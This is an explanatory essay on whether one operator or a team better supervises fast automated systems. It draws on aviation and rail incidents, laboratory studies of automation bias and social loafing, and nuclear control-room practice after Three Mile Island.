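# Team versus single-person human oversight of fast automated response systems

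## Supervising a system that acts faster than people

People who oversee an automated system watch it run, step in when it goes wrong, and answer for the result. Power stations and cockpits have had such jobs for decades. The job becomes unusual when the system can finish an action before anyone has worked out what the action is. How many people should then watch the system, and how they should divide the work, depends a good deal on how many seconds they have.

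On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising over the Gulf of Mexico in smooth air, with the autopilot on, when its nose dropped. The dive lasted about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to the French investigation bureau, BEA, in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent copy of the US accident records. The pilots neither caused nor ended the dive. New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026) reports that one flight-control computer sent a false command to the tail and a second computer took over within seconds. The crew then turned for Tampa.

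Both the dive and its correction were fast automated responses, which are actions a system takes on its own in less time than people usually need to judge them. Most such responses are wanted, such as a reactor shutdown or a car's swerve. A single accountable operator is one named person who monitors the system, may intervene, and answers for the outcome. Team oversight is supervision by two or more people with defined roles, usually with one in command, like the captain of an airliner.

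### Before, during and after

People can supervise a fast system before, during and after it acts. Beforehand, they decide what it may do, under which conditions, and how far it may go. While an action is under way, they can stop or change it. Afterwards, they can recover from its effects.

After the JetBlue dive, the work to prevent a repeat took about a month. Airbus engineers found that the computer's software had failed to catch a corrupted value, and on 28 November 2025 the company told airlines to change it. European and American regulators made the change mandatory the same day, grounding about 6,000 aircraft until mechanics had done the work. At that pace, a team can argue, check and ask for a second opinion with almost no delay to the work.

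Sometimes people can act only at the third moment. In September 2026, a fault in Britain's air traffic control system led to 2,000 flight cancellations after a request for an aircraft's identification code collided with a more urgent request. The operator's investigation concluded that a difference of one millisecond either way would have avoided the fault, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK air traffic control outage caused by ‘software defect’* (2026). No controller could have intervened in that time. Controllers instead handed flights over manually, at reduced capacity, until engineers understood the problem.

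Recovery after an automatic stop can also be dangerous. In October 2026 a computer failure disabled the train-protection system on the high-speed line between Madrid and Seville, and six trains stopped automatically, as the designers intended. During the restart, a controller in Madrid authorised one train to proceed at normal speed while another stood ahead of it near Urda, in Toledo province. The crash that followed had killed 68 people by the count in *Toledo train crash* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026). The investigation is still open.

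### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment at which intervention still helps. Nuclear engineers use a similar measure. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* defines the available time as running from the event that causes the trouble until action no longer helps, and operators must both diagnose the problem and carry out the action within it. Any delay before the first alarm therefore leaves them less time. For manual actions during fires, guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, asks for timed demonstrations rather than estimates alone, with staff carrying out the actions as far as they can.

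One person has to notice the trouble, understand it, decide and act, so the time needed is the sum of those four steps. A team also has to coordinate, so its members spend additional time and attention informing, asking and waiting for each other.

In an invented example, an alarm sounds and an intervention helps only if it comes within 40 seconds. The figures below are also invented.

| Who supervises | Notice | Understand | Decide | Act | Coordinate | Total |
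| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One operator | 8 s | 15 s | 5 s | 4 s | none | 32 s, in time |
| Two people, same work plus talk | 8 s | 15 s | 5 s | 4 s | 12 s | 44 s, too late |
| Two people working in parallel | 8 s | 5 s | 5 s | 4 s | 12 s | 34 s, in time |

In the last row, the two people split the diagnosis. One reads the alarm list while the other checks the machine, which cuts the time needed to understand the problem from 15 seconds to 5 and lets the intervention succeed. But working as a pair adds 12 seconds elsewhere, so they finish in 34 seconds, compared with 32 for the lone operator. The second person is therefore useful here only if the pair is more likely to be right, which experiments have to establish.

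The 12 seconds are also the least trustworthy number in the table. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe an "escalation principle": the faster, stranger and more critical a situation gets, the more monitoring and communication it demands from the team. Talk that takes 12 seconds in a drill may take 20 in a real emergency, and the parallel pair fails once it goes above 18. (The lone operator's 15 seconds of understanding would presumably stretch as well, and there are 8 seconds to spare.)

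If the window shrinks to five seconds, about the length of the JetBlue dive, the hypothetical operator won't even notice the problem in time. Drill could cut the time spent understanding and deciding to almost nothing, but someone still has to perceive a signal and move a hand. Extra colleagues can take over part of the diagnosis, but they can't make the quickest person react faster, and every exchange between them adds time. Once the window is shorter than human reaction time, the number of people on shift makes no difference during it, and people can contribute only beforehand or afterwards.

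In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that people can shut down a process by hand if it can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. With less time, operators may "buy time" with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they need no thought. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she held that they should not build the process.

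### Four uses for a second person

When there is enough time for people to matter, a second person can do four quite different things.

The first is to catch what one person misses. This calls for redundant monitoring, in which two people watch the same thing. It worked once on the Madrid–Seville line that morning. Sáiz-Pardo reports that another train driver, also told to resume normal running, objected that the rules required him to proceed on sight, ready for an obstacle. The controller agreed and corrected the order, but the train that crashed never got the correction.

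According to Igea (2026), in *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off*, a train ran for 17 minutes before it hit another, while at least five people in the Madrid control centre were responsible for monitoring the line and the two trains. A high-speed train needs a little over 100 seconds at most to stop, so a warning would have helped for roughly the first 15 minutes. What the five saw is not publicly known. One possible explanation is social loafing, which means putting in less effort because responsibility for a task is shared. The jobs that Igea lists suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the five were mostly watching different things. One person managed the section of track, another followed alerts from trains along the whole route, another followed communications alerts, others watched the security cameras, and a manager ran the room. People with separate tasks do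 not check each other's work just because they share a room.

Team members can also help by sharing the workload, even if they don't check each other's work. When an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the tower had combined two controller positions into one. CNN's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, counted this among the causes. The NTSB linked the combined position to duties done in the wrong order and to missing safety alerts. A second controller would have helped by taking half the work.

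A second person may also be there to authorise an action before it happens. Waiting for approval uses some of the time available to respond, and the protection is only as good as the authoriser's information. At Urda, authorising the action was the mistake.

Finally, somebody may have to take over from a colleague who is incapacitated. The stand-in must be qualified and close by but need not watch the screens all day. However, someone who has to take over in a hurry acts on minimal information. Bainbridge noticed this problem in process plants, where operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

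A rota that serves one purpose of team oversight may be useless for another. Two operators who each watch half the screens share the workload but don't catch each other's misses. A qualified colleague asleep down the corridor can replace a sick operator within minutes but won't spot a wrong reading. A manager on the telephone can only authorise a shutdown. A rule that requires "two people on shift" doesn't specify which purpose the second person should serve.

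### Why watching fails

Bainbridge's paper is the usual starting point for explaining why capable people supervise automation badly. Her ironies begin with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable, automates whatever can be automated, and leaves the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, including monitoring. Citing vigilance studies from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, an effect called vigilance decline. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

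The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so a person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The monitor can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task". Meanwhile, the monitor's skills for taking over fade from lack of use, and the job is both very boring and very responsible. She argued that calling in a second person does not solve the problem, because a supervisor who has not practised cannot take over either. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, similarly states in a design standard that users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively, and that less involvement may slow their responses in an emergency.

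*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which takes up Bainbridge's idea of irony, argues against seeing people as the weak part of the system. It criticizes the human factors profession for treating variation in human performance as something to eliminate or control, although few of the profession's own remedies would work without it. The Spanish driver who objected to his orders is a fair example of useful variation.

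Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of checking other information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation gave no alert. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction even though other information contradicts it.

Two fatal crashes in 2024 were at least partly omission errors. In each, a Ford with hands-free driving ran into stationary vehicles, and neither the driver nor the system braked or steered away. The NTSB blamed overreliance on the automation. But *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) also reports that one driver was intoxicated and using a phone and that a navigation system had probably distracted the other, so the automation doesn't fully explain the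 crashes. Kahn and colleagues give the British Post Office as an example of trust in a wrong output. A faulty accounting system there led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People believed the software despite substantial evidence against it, even though they had enough time and colleagues to check it.

Another problem is automation surprise, in which the system does something that its supervisors did not expect or cannot explain. The idea comes mostly from Nadine Sarter and David Woods's cockpit research. Their NASA report (1993) brought together their studies of how pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they then described how flexible automation burdens its supervisor, who must keep track of which mode the machine is in and what it is doing in that mode.

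Woods and Sarter reported in 1998 that automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, they have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They also found that crews seldom learn from their displays that the automation is not doing what they expect. Crews usually notice only after the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then there may be too little time to recover.

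Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts two accounts of automation surprise. One looks for the fault in an individual's thinking, the other in how people and machines together make sense of a situation. A second pilot is a natural remedy under the first account, since a colleague might notice the problem sooner. The remedy looks weaker under the second, because both pilots had the same training and are reading the same uninformative display. The degree to which one person's failure makes a second person's failure more likely is called dependence, and nuclear analysts quantify it.

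### Who has the job and who gets the blame

"Responsible" can mean at least four things. A person can have a task, such as watching a screen, or the authority to stop or overrule the system. Somebody has to answer for the outcome, which means explaining it and perhaps losing a job over it. Somebody may also be legally liable, which courts decide.

The people blamed when a fast automated system fails are often not the people who were supervising it at the time. After the British outage, Ryanair demanded the resignation of the air traffic operator's chief executive, who had no direct part in the failure. After the JetBlue dive, passengers sued the airline and the manufacturer. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that they allege JetBlue already knew of problems with the flight computers. They also dispute Airbus's explanation that radiation had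 corrupted the data, citing BEA's remark that the dive probably came during a switch between computers.

An official investigation can identify a cause without settling who is liable. The Independent's *Three flight attendants injured after missed turbulence warning, report says* describes an NTSB investigation which found that a controller responsible for passing on a turbulence warning had failed to do so. NTSB reports do not determine liability, and plaintiffs cannot use them as evidence in civil suits for damages.

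A single accountable operator has the task, the authority to carry it out, and responsibility for the outcome. This arrangement is clear, and it is fair as long as the operator has time to act. The JetBlue pilots had authority over the aircraft but no usable time, while the controller in Madrid had both. Spain's transport minister called the controller's decision "inexplicable" and, according to Sáiz-Pardo, said that the authorisation alone had led to the crash, though Igea reports the same minister saying that no single individual could bear the blame. Investigators are still asking whether anyone had pressed the controller to get the trains moving.

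## Experiments comparing one monitor with two

In laboratory experiments, psychologists give the same automated system, with the same faults, to people working alone and to people working in pairs, then count the faults each group misses. This is close to rerunning the morning in the Madrid control centre with one person watching the line instead of five, which nobody can do.

Two monitors should do far better than one if their failures are independent. If each fails one time in ten, both fail together only one time in a hundred. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) points out that two people who know about each other don't meet this condition, since each may work differently because the other is there.

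Adding a second person could improve monitoring or make it worse. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on experiments from the late 1990s, reviews the earlier evidence. People often perform familiar tasks better in company, which psychologists call social facilitation, but they also loaf in groups. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

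### An aid that was usually right

Linda Skitka's group in Chicago ran its experiments with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. They used a NASA computer program that mimics part of an airline pilot's work. The participant followed a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention, while also watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft's symbol passed a marked point on the map, the participant had to press the right button. A neglected gauge left the red zone by itself after 10 seconds, so the participant had that long to respond to it.

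An automated aid in one corner of the screen announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told participants that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Before adding a second person, the researchers tested whether the aid alone made people less watchful. They gave the aid to half of 80 students, and all 80 handled the same 100 events over eight short flights. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

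Overall, students with the aid still did better than those without it, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events against 84. The misses did not come from overestimating the aid, since students guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. But those who made the most errors tended to agree afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for watching, much as a social loafer does with a colleague.

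For the crew experiment, the researchers recruited 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Each one- or two-person crew flew four flights with an aid that again failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the researchers randomly chose one student as the "pilot", who did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the gauges and the map, and also worked through 75 two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

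Across all conditions, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. Crew size had no significant effect on either.

The same experiment tried two cheaper remedies. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, and it made no difference. The researchers also varied the training, with more success:

| What the crew learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
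| --- | --- |
| They can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make these two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the training about errors made a significant difference, and it did not reduce omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction prompts people to remember the training, but nothing prompts them when an alarm is missing.

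### How much the null result shows

The journal version of this experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), describes teams and solo performers as equally likely to miss events. The experiment did not detect a difference between them, but this does not prove that one monitor is as good as two. The NASA report also does not give separate averages for pairs and for people alone.

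The number of omission errors varied a lot from crew to crew, with a standard deviation of 1.81. By a rough calculation, with 48 crews on each side, the averages for pairs and solo monitors had to differ by about 0.7 errors to be statistically significant. If pairs really do make a quarter fewer omission errors, a reduction well worth having in a control room, the experiment would more likely than not have missed it.

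The experiment would probably have detected a benefit as large as the one engineers calculate by multiplying two people's error rates, though. The average crew missed about 31 percent of the events that the aid failed to announce, or 1.85 out of six. Two independent monitors with that miss rate would both miss the same event about 10 percent of the time, or 0.6 out of six. The result is therefore good evidence against simply multiplying the error rates, but only weak evidence that a second person adds nothing.

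The set-up also made it hard for the co-pilot to help. Only the pilot could press a button, so a co-pilot who spotted a red gauge had to tell the pilot, who had to understand and respond before the 10 seconds ran out. If they were too slow, the event counted as a miss even though one of them had seen it. The co-pilot was also busy with arithmetic. A student pair with a few minutes of practice has none of the habits that airlines drill into crews, such as fixed phrases for calling out a deviation. As Cymek and colleagues observe, the experiment did not measure how much each person monitored, so its results can't distinguish a co-pilot who stopped looking from one who looked but couldn't get the pilot to respond in time.

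NASA Ames ran a parallel simulator study with professional pilots, all flying in pairs. Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in these crews too, so training and experience don't make a two-person crew immune to it. Because no control group flew the same scenarios alone, the study can't show whether a lone pilot would have done worse.

### Checking a chemical plant in Berlin

Dietrich Manzey's research group at the Technical University of Berlin removed conversation from the task and recorded every check each person made.

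Participants sat at a simulated control desk for a chemical plant and did three jobs at once. They ordered chemicals, which required timed mental arithmetic, and exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. They also supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another and announced its next action. To check a diagnosis, they had to click open two readings, such as temperature and pressure. They had five seconds to start, and each reading they opened gave them three more. As in most real plants, checking competed with other work and was nearly always unnecessary.

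In two early experiments, by Domeinski and others in 2007 and by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel in 2013, some participants believed that a partner was supervising the same automation. These participants checked the automation less than people who thought they were alone, and were more likely to miss its failures. This was social loafing, but it left open whether two people monitor better than one, because two people who each check a bit less may still check more between them. The solo participants in those experiments had checked almost everything, so a pair could hardly have done better.

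Cymek and colleagues addressed that question with 36 participants, nearly all of them students. Paired participants met their partners, sat at neighbouring desks separated by a partition, and were not allowed to talk. They shared only the task of supervising the automation. The experimenters told them that only the team's result would count and that neither would know when the other had found an error. Over 48 minutes the automation made 144 diagnoses, all correct, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many faults they caught. For a pair, a diagnosis counted as checked if at least one partner had opened both readings.

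| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both members of a pair, combined | 125.00 | 87% |
| Two people, each as careful as a person alone (calculated) | about 137 | 95% |

Each member of a pair checked about a quarter less than a person working alone, a significant difference. The pair's combined figure was higher than the single person's (125 against 112), but not significantly. Judging by the averages, pairs achieved roughly half the improvement that two fully diligent people would have made.

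Here, too, a result that is not significant doesn't rule out a real difference. If the researchers split their participants evenly, there were only nine real pairs, and a real advantage of 13 checks could fail to reach significance in so small a sample. The data therefore fit the paper's conclusion that loafing can "fully compensate" the gain from a second person, but they also fit a modest gain.

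The change over time may matter more for real control rooms. The pairs were ahead during the first two of twelve blocks. After that, the solo participants checked slightly more, perhaps because they had got used to the task, while members of pairs checked slightly less, and the pairs' lead almost vanished. This happened in under an hour, with automation that made no errors. The experiment did not test whether the decline continues through an eight-hour shift.

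In an influential account of why people hold back, Karau and Williams argue that people put effort into a shared task to the extent that they expect their own effort to help bring about a result they value. One diligent person can check every diagnosis, so the second person's work seldom changes anything, and nobody can tell afterwards who did the checking. The participants don't seem to have felt that they were slacking. In the questionnaires, people in pairs reported about as much motivation and sense of liability as people working alone, so a supervisor who asks two operators whether they are both paying attention will probably learn little from the answer.

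The loss grows with the number of people. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan, who studied guards at nuclear sites. If social loafing lowers each person's reliability by about 15 percent with every person added, a crew of two or three is still more reliable than a single operator, but larger crews become less reliable and eventually do worse than one person. The 15 percent figure is assumed rather than measured, but the calculation is a reason for caution about adding a third or fourth monitor after an accident in which two missed something.

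### When people expect to see their own results

The paired participants in Berlin were told that only the team's performance would count, a condition in which loafing should be worst. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested what happens when that condition changes. In two experiments, some people supervised the automation alone and others with a partner. Some of the paired participants were also told that only the team's performance mattered, while the rest expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment.

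When people did not expect individual feedback, those in pairs made significantly fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer of the automation's failures than those working alone. Even when Cymek combined the partners' scores, the pairs did no better than a single person. When people expected individual feedback, each partner made about as many checks and found about as many failures as a person working alone, and together the partners did better than one person.

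This is the clearest result of these experiments, because the number of people stayed the same and the only change was in what they expected to happen afterwards. The remedy also needs no third person and takes no time during the emergency, since the feedback comes later.

Grading operators this way would be hard at work, because a reliable system fails so rarely that an operator could go for years without a failure to be graded on. The Berlin software could record every reading a participant opened. A control room could do the same and show operators how often they had checked, whether or not anything was wrong, but people who know that someone counts their clicks may click without thinking. We also can't tell from the 2018 experiments whether the effect would last, because a participant who expects one report at the end of a session is in a different position from an operator who has received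 the same monthly report for five years.

### Being told and feeling accountable

Mosier and Skitka's group tried to get airline pilots to check more by telling them that they were accountable, but the results were disappointing. This should have worked if the prospect of a personal result makes people check.

In the experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe in *Automation bias*, pilots with experience of computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation created opportunities for both kinds of error. The experimenters made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling strongly accountable for how they worked with the automation, regardless of which group they were in, double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

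The second finding is a correlation that the researchers looked for after the fact. Careful pilots may be the kind of people who both check their instruments and feel accountable, in which case making other pilots feel accountable would not make them more careful. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had described parallel studies of this sense of accountability with students and with commercial pilots.

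Students seem to respond better than pilots to being held accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, says an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) showed that accountability can improve performance. Professional pilots in a simulator may already assume that somebody is judging them, so telling them this adds little, while students playing a computer game for course credit may not assume it. The pilots' experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

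Naming a single accountable operator on a rota is imposed accountability, and the pilots' results give little reason to think that it makes the person more watchful. Accountability worked in Berlin when people expected somebody to separate their own work from their partner's and report on it. A person who works alone has this by default, because nobody else could have done the work, but a pair has it only if somebody sets it up.

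### Checking one after the other

In the experiments so far, the two people watched at the same time. Many organisations instead have a second person check what the first has already checked, for instance when an analyst approves an automated action that a colleague has reviewed. Unlike simultaneous monitors, the second person starts out knowing how good the first one is.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied two people inspecting in sequence, using a simulated quality check on chemical products. The second person could see that the first made almost no errors. Over time, people in the second position checked less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole inspection alone. A more accurate first inspector gives the second less reason to check, even though the result then depends more on whether the second catches the few defects that are left.

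*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a follow-up on double inspection, gives reasons to expect loafing even if the first inspector's findings are hidden from the second to prevent it. The two inspectors still duplicate each other's work, and it is still difficult to assess what either contributed.

The first inspector can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and the students had to move a small window across each one to see it sharply, so the software could record where they looked and for how long. Half the students worked alone. The others received boards on which an industrial robot arm had supposedly marked the defects in red. The robot's inspection was staged,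 and the researchers had placed the marks. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session but left out five defects in the last quarter.

Students working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, and students working after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups looked equally hard by every measure the researchers chose. They uncovered around 90 percent of each image, spent about the same time on it, and gave similar ratings for their effort and sense of responsibility. The researchers think that the students with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this to an earlier study in which most pilots looked at the display showing the active autopilot mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

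If that is right, it undermines the easiest form of individual feedback, a log of the readings each person opened, because these students would have scored perfectly on it. To find out whether people are really checking, a supervisor would have to plant a fault occasionally and see who reports it.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this one study. The analysis included only 42 students. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.06. The two groups also differed in more than whether they had a partner, because only the robot's group saw red marks. A bright mark on one part of a board may draw the eye away from the rest, so the students may have missed defects for that reason and not because they were leaving the work to a teammate. In Skitka's experiments, students also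 missed more when they had an aid, although nobody called the aid a partner.

In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues propose the term "algorithmic loafing" for mindlessly following a machine's recommendation out of reluctance to think it through. This is a possible explanation for such errors, not an experimental result, and it overlaps a good deal with what psychologists in the 1990s called automation bias.

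Broader evidence on people working with AI points the same way, although it doesn't compare one human supervisor with two. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of a person and an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That standard is demanding, because a combination that is right 90 percent of the time fails it if the AI alone is right 95 percent of the time, even if the person alone is right only 80 percent of the time. *READY or Not* treats the success rate of human review as something to measure, or at least to state as an assumption, and a company could do the same for a second reviewer.

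All of these studies took place in laboratories or simulators, mostly with students. Cymek told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, that this was the main limitation and that researchers now need to test skilled workers in their own workplaces. The setting could bias the results in either direction. People in an experiment know they are being watched, so they may loaf less than they would on a quiet night shift. But students have no licence or colleagues to lose, and nobody gets hurt if a simulated reactor overheats, so they may also loaf more than skilled workers would.

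### Dividing the work instead of doubling it

Two people who supervise several machines can either share responsibility for all of them or divide the machines between them.

When pairs in the Berlin experiment pooled responsibility, the two members made about 169 full checks between them but covered only 125 of the 144 diagnoses, because both members checked about 44 of them. If each had been responsible for 72 diagnoses, the same number of checks would have been more than enough to cover all 144. Dividing the work should also discourage loafing, since every unchecked diagnosis would belong to one identifiable person. The experiment did not test this arrangement, so the gain in coverage is only a calculation, and people might have behaved differently.

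But when two people divide the monitoring, neither checks the other's half, and one may get five alarms while the other gets none. If they share all of it, the idle person can help, but the two must notice the imbalance and agree on who takes what, which adds work just when alarms are piling up.

Skitka's co-pilots had to check what the pilot was watching and also do separate work that a real pilot would want to hand over. The multiplications took time away from the gauges. The same happens in any two-person crew whose second member is supposed to catch errors and also handle the radio. With five or ten seconds for each event, as in these experiments, a crew has no time to discuss who should watch what, so someone has to decide before the shift begins.

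## Nuclear control rooms and who is available minute by minute

A nuclear reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down without waiting for anyone in the control room to decide. It compares pressures, temperatures and other readings with preset limits. If any reading passes its limit, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Hanauer, 1982) lists cooling the core and closing the barriers against a radioactive release as two other immediate jobs that reactors worldwide left to machines.

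People take over after the automatic systems have acted, and the crew has to check that those actions worked. After shutdown the fuel still gives off heat equal to about 6 percent of the reactor's full power as its radioactive material decays, and somebody has to keep removing that heat for days. Hanauer, of the NRC staff, wrote that equipment designers had decided which jobs went to machines and which to people. In 1981 the NRC recommended that plants already running first establish how the jobs were actually divided.

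### The first half hour

Before a reactor gets a licence, analysts calculate whether it would survive a long list of accidents, and they may count on an operator's help only after a set delay. In Britain the delay is about 30 minutes. Under *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, engineers should design safety systems that keep a plant within its limits for that long without anyone having to start, moderate or switch off a safety action. The delay is measured from when the instruments first show that protection is needed. The guidance also covers actions that operators may take sooner.

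Germany also uses a 30-minute delay, but American practice varies more. Analysts of boiling-water reactors traditionally assumed that operators did nothing for the first ten minutes after a large pipe break. The American standard for this delay, ANSI/ANS-58.8, adds the time for diagnosis to the time for carrying out the action.

The delay exists because a crew, like any other supervisor, needs time to work through the steps from noticing a problem to acting on it, and a reactor accident can set off a hundred alarms before anyone has finished reading the first. If designers could count on a correct human response after two minutes, they could leave out a pump or an automatic valve, and the plant would then depend on people when they know least about what is happening.

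But the delay limits only what the designer may assume. Operators can still reach the controls during the first half hour and can switch off equipment that is working.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The turbine shut down and pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit. A relief valve opened to let out steam, and about eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped. These automatic responses were correct. But the relief valve then stuck open when it should have closed, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape through it.

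The control panel's light for this valve showed only whether the system was signalling the valve to open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the crew concluded that the valve was shut.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the circuit. The crew was watching the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the circuit's pressure. The level was rising, and they had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely. Within five minutes of the first alarm, they had stopped one emergency pump and cut back the flow from another. The circuit was actually losing water, but the level was misleading because the leak was at the top of the pressuriser and steam was forming elsewhere in the circuit.

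Adding people did not solve the problem at first. Two operators were in the control room when the accident began, and their foreman and shift supervisor joined them within minutes. A senior engineer arrived less than an hour later and was also baffled, because he had never seen a full pressuriser together with low pressure. They were all reading the same panel. The leak continued for two hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one. A supervisor who had come in for the next shift is usually credited with this. About half of the core melted.

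An inquiry that the NRC commissioned from a Washington law firm blamed the accident on "important factors not within the operators' control", among them poor training, poor procedures, misleading instruments and a badly designed control room. Many people called it operator error, but Hanauer thought the inquiry's conclusion was "right on the mark". He wrote that before the accident the whole nuclear enterprise had emphasised hardware and neglected people.

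### An engineer with no controls to work

The NRC's first remedy was to add another person. Its action plan aimed to have enough qualified people on every shift, and one item in *Task I.A* created the shift technical advisor, who has an engineering or science education and extra training in how the plant behaves during accidents. Because the advisor does not operate the controls, he or she is free to check whether the crew's explanation fits the readings.

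The NRC required the advisor to reach the control room within ten minutes, and some plants let advisors work 24-hour shifts and sleep on site. At Three Mile Island, such an advisor could easily have arrived after the crew had cut back the emergency pumps, but would still have had more than two hours to notice the mistake.

From 1985 the NRC let plants combine the job of shift technical advisor with that of a senior operator who had suitable engineering qualifications. This puts the engineer in the room from the start and saves a salary. However, an advisor who is also directing the response can no longer assess it with detachment, and the crew has one fewer person who might see the accident differently.

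### Procedures that don't start with a diagnosis

Before the accident, emergency procedures were organised by event. The crew first had to identify what was wrong, such as a broken steam pipe or a reactor coolant leak, and then open the matching procedure. A crew that misidentified the event could follow every step correctly and still take the wrong actions for the actual fault.

After the accident the NRC had plants rewrite these procedures around symptoms. Whatever caused the shutdown, the crew now starts with the same checks, such as whether the control rods are in and whether the safety pumps are running. They then keep checking a short list of functions that the plant must not lose. Westinghouse reactors have six, in order of priority: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel, protecting the containment building,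 and keeping enough water in the circuit. For each function, the crew answers a few yes-or-no questions about instrument readings to arrive at a colour. If the colour is red, they go straight to a procedure for restoring that function.

Modern procedures would have helped at Three Mile Island even if nobody had found the stuck valve. Under them, a crew may not stop the emergency pumps because of the pressuriser level alone. The water must also be, for example, well below its boiling point at the current pressure. That morning it wasn't, so the pumps would have stayed on.

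A model that Hanauer borrowed from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explains why this change matters. People act at one of three levels: by practised habit, by following stored rules, or by reasoning from how the system works. Reasoning is the slowest, and a crew has to fall back on it when no rule seems to fit. A procedure based on symptoms lets the crew keep following rules for longer.

Crews still have to do some diagnosis. Westinghouse crews move to a procedure for a specific accident once they have identified it, and somebody has to notice if an instrument is wrong. The advisor's training in plant behaviour is mostly for cases like these.

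### Who reads, who acts and who checks

An NRC description of control-room duties lists five positions: shift manager, unit supervisor, shift technical advisor, unit operator and non-licensed operator. In an emergency at a typical American plant, the unit supervisor reads the procedure aloud, one step at a time. An operator at the panel repeats the instruction, carries it out and reports the result, and the supervisor confirms the report before going on. The advisor separately works through the list of safety functions. The shift manager has overall command and decides whether to declare an emergency, but stays out of the step-by-step work. Non-licensed operators go out into the plant to work valves by hand.

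Repeating instructions takes time, but the automatic systems give the operators that time. With this arrangement, two people hear every instruction, and the one reading the procedure isn't distracted by looking for a switch.

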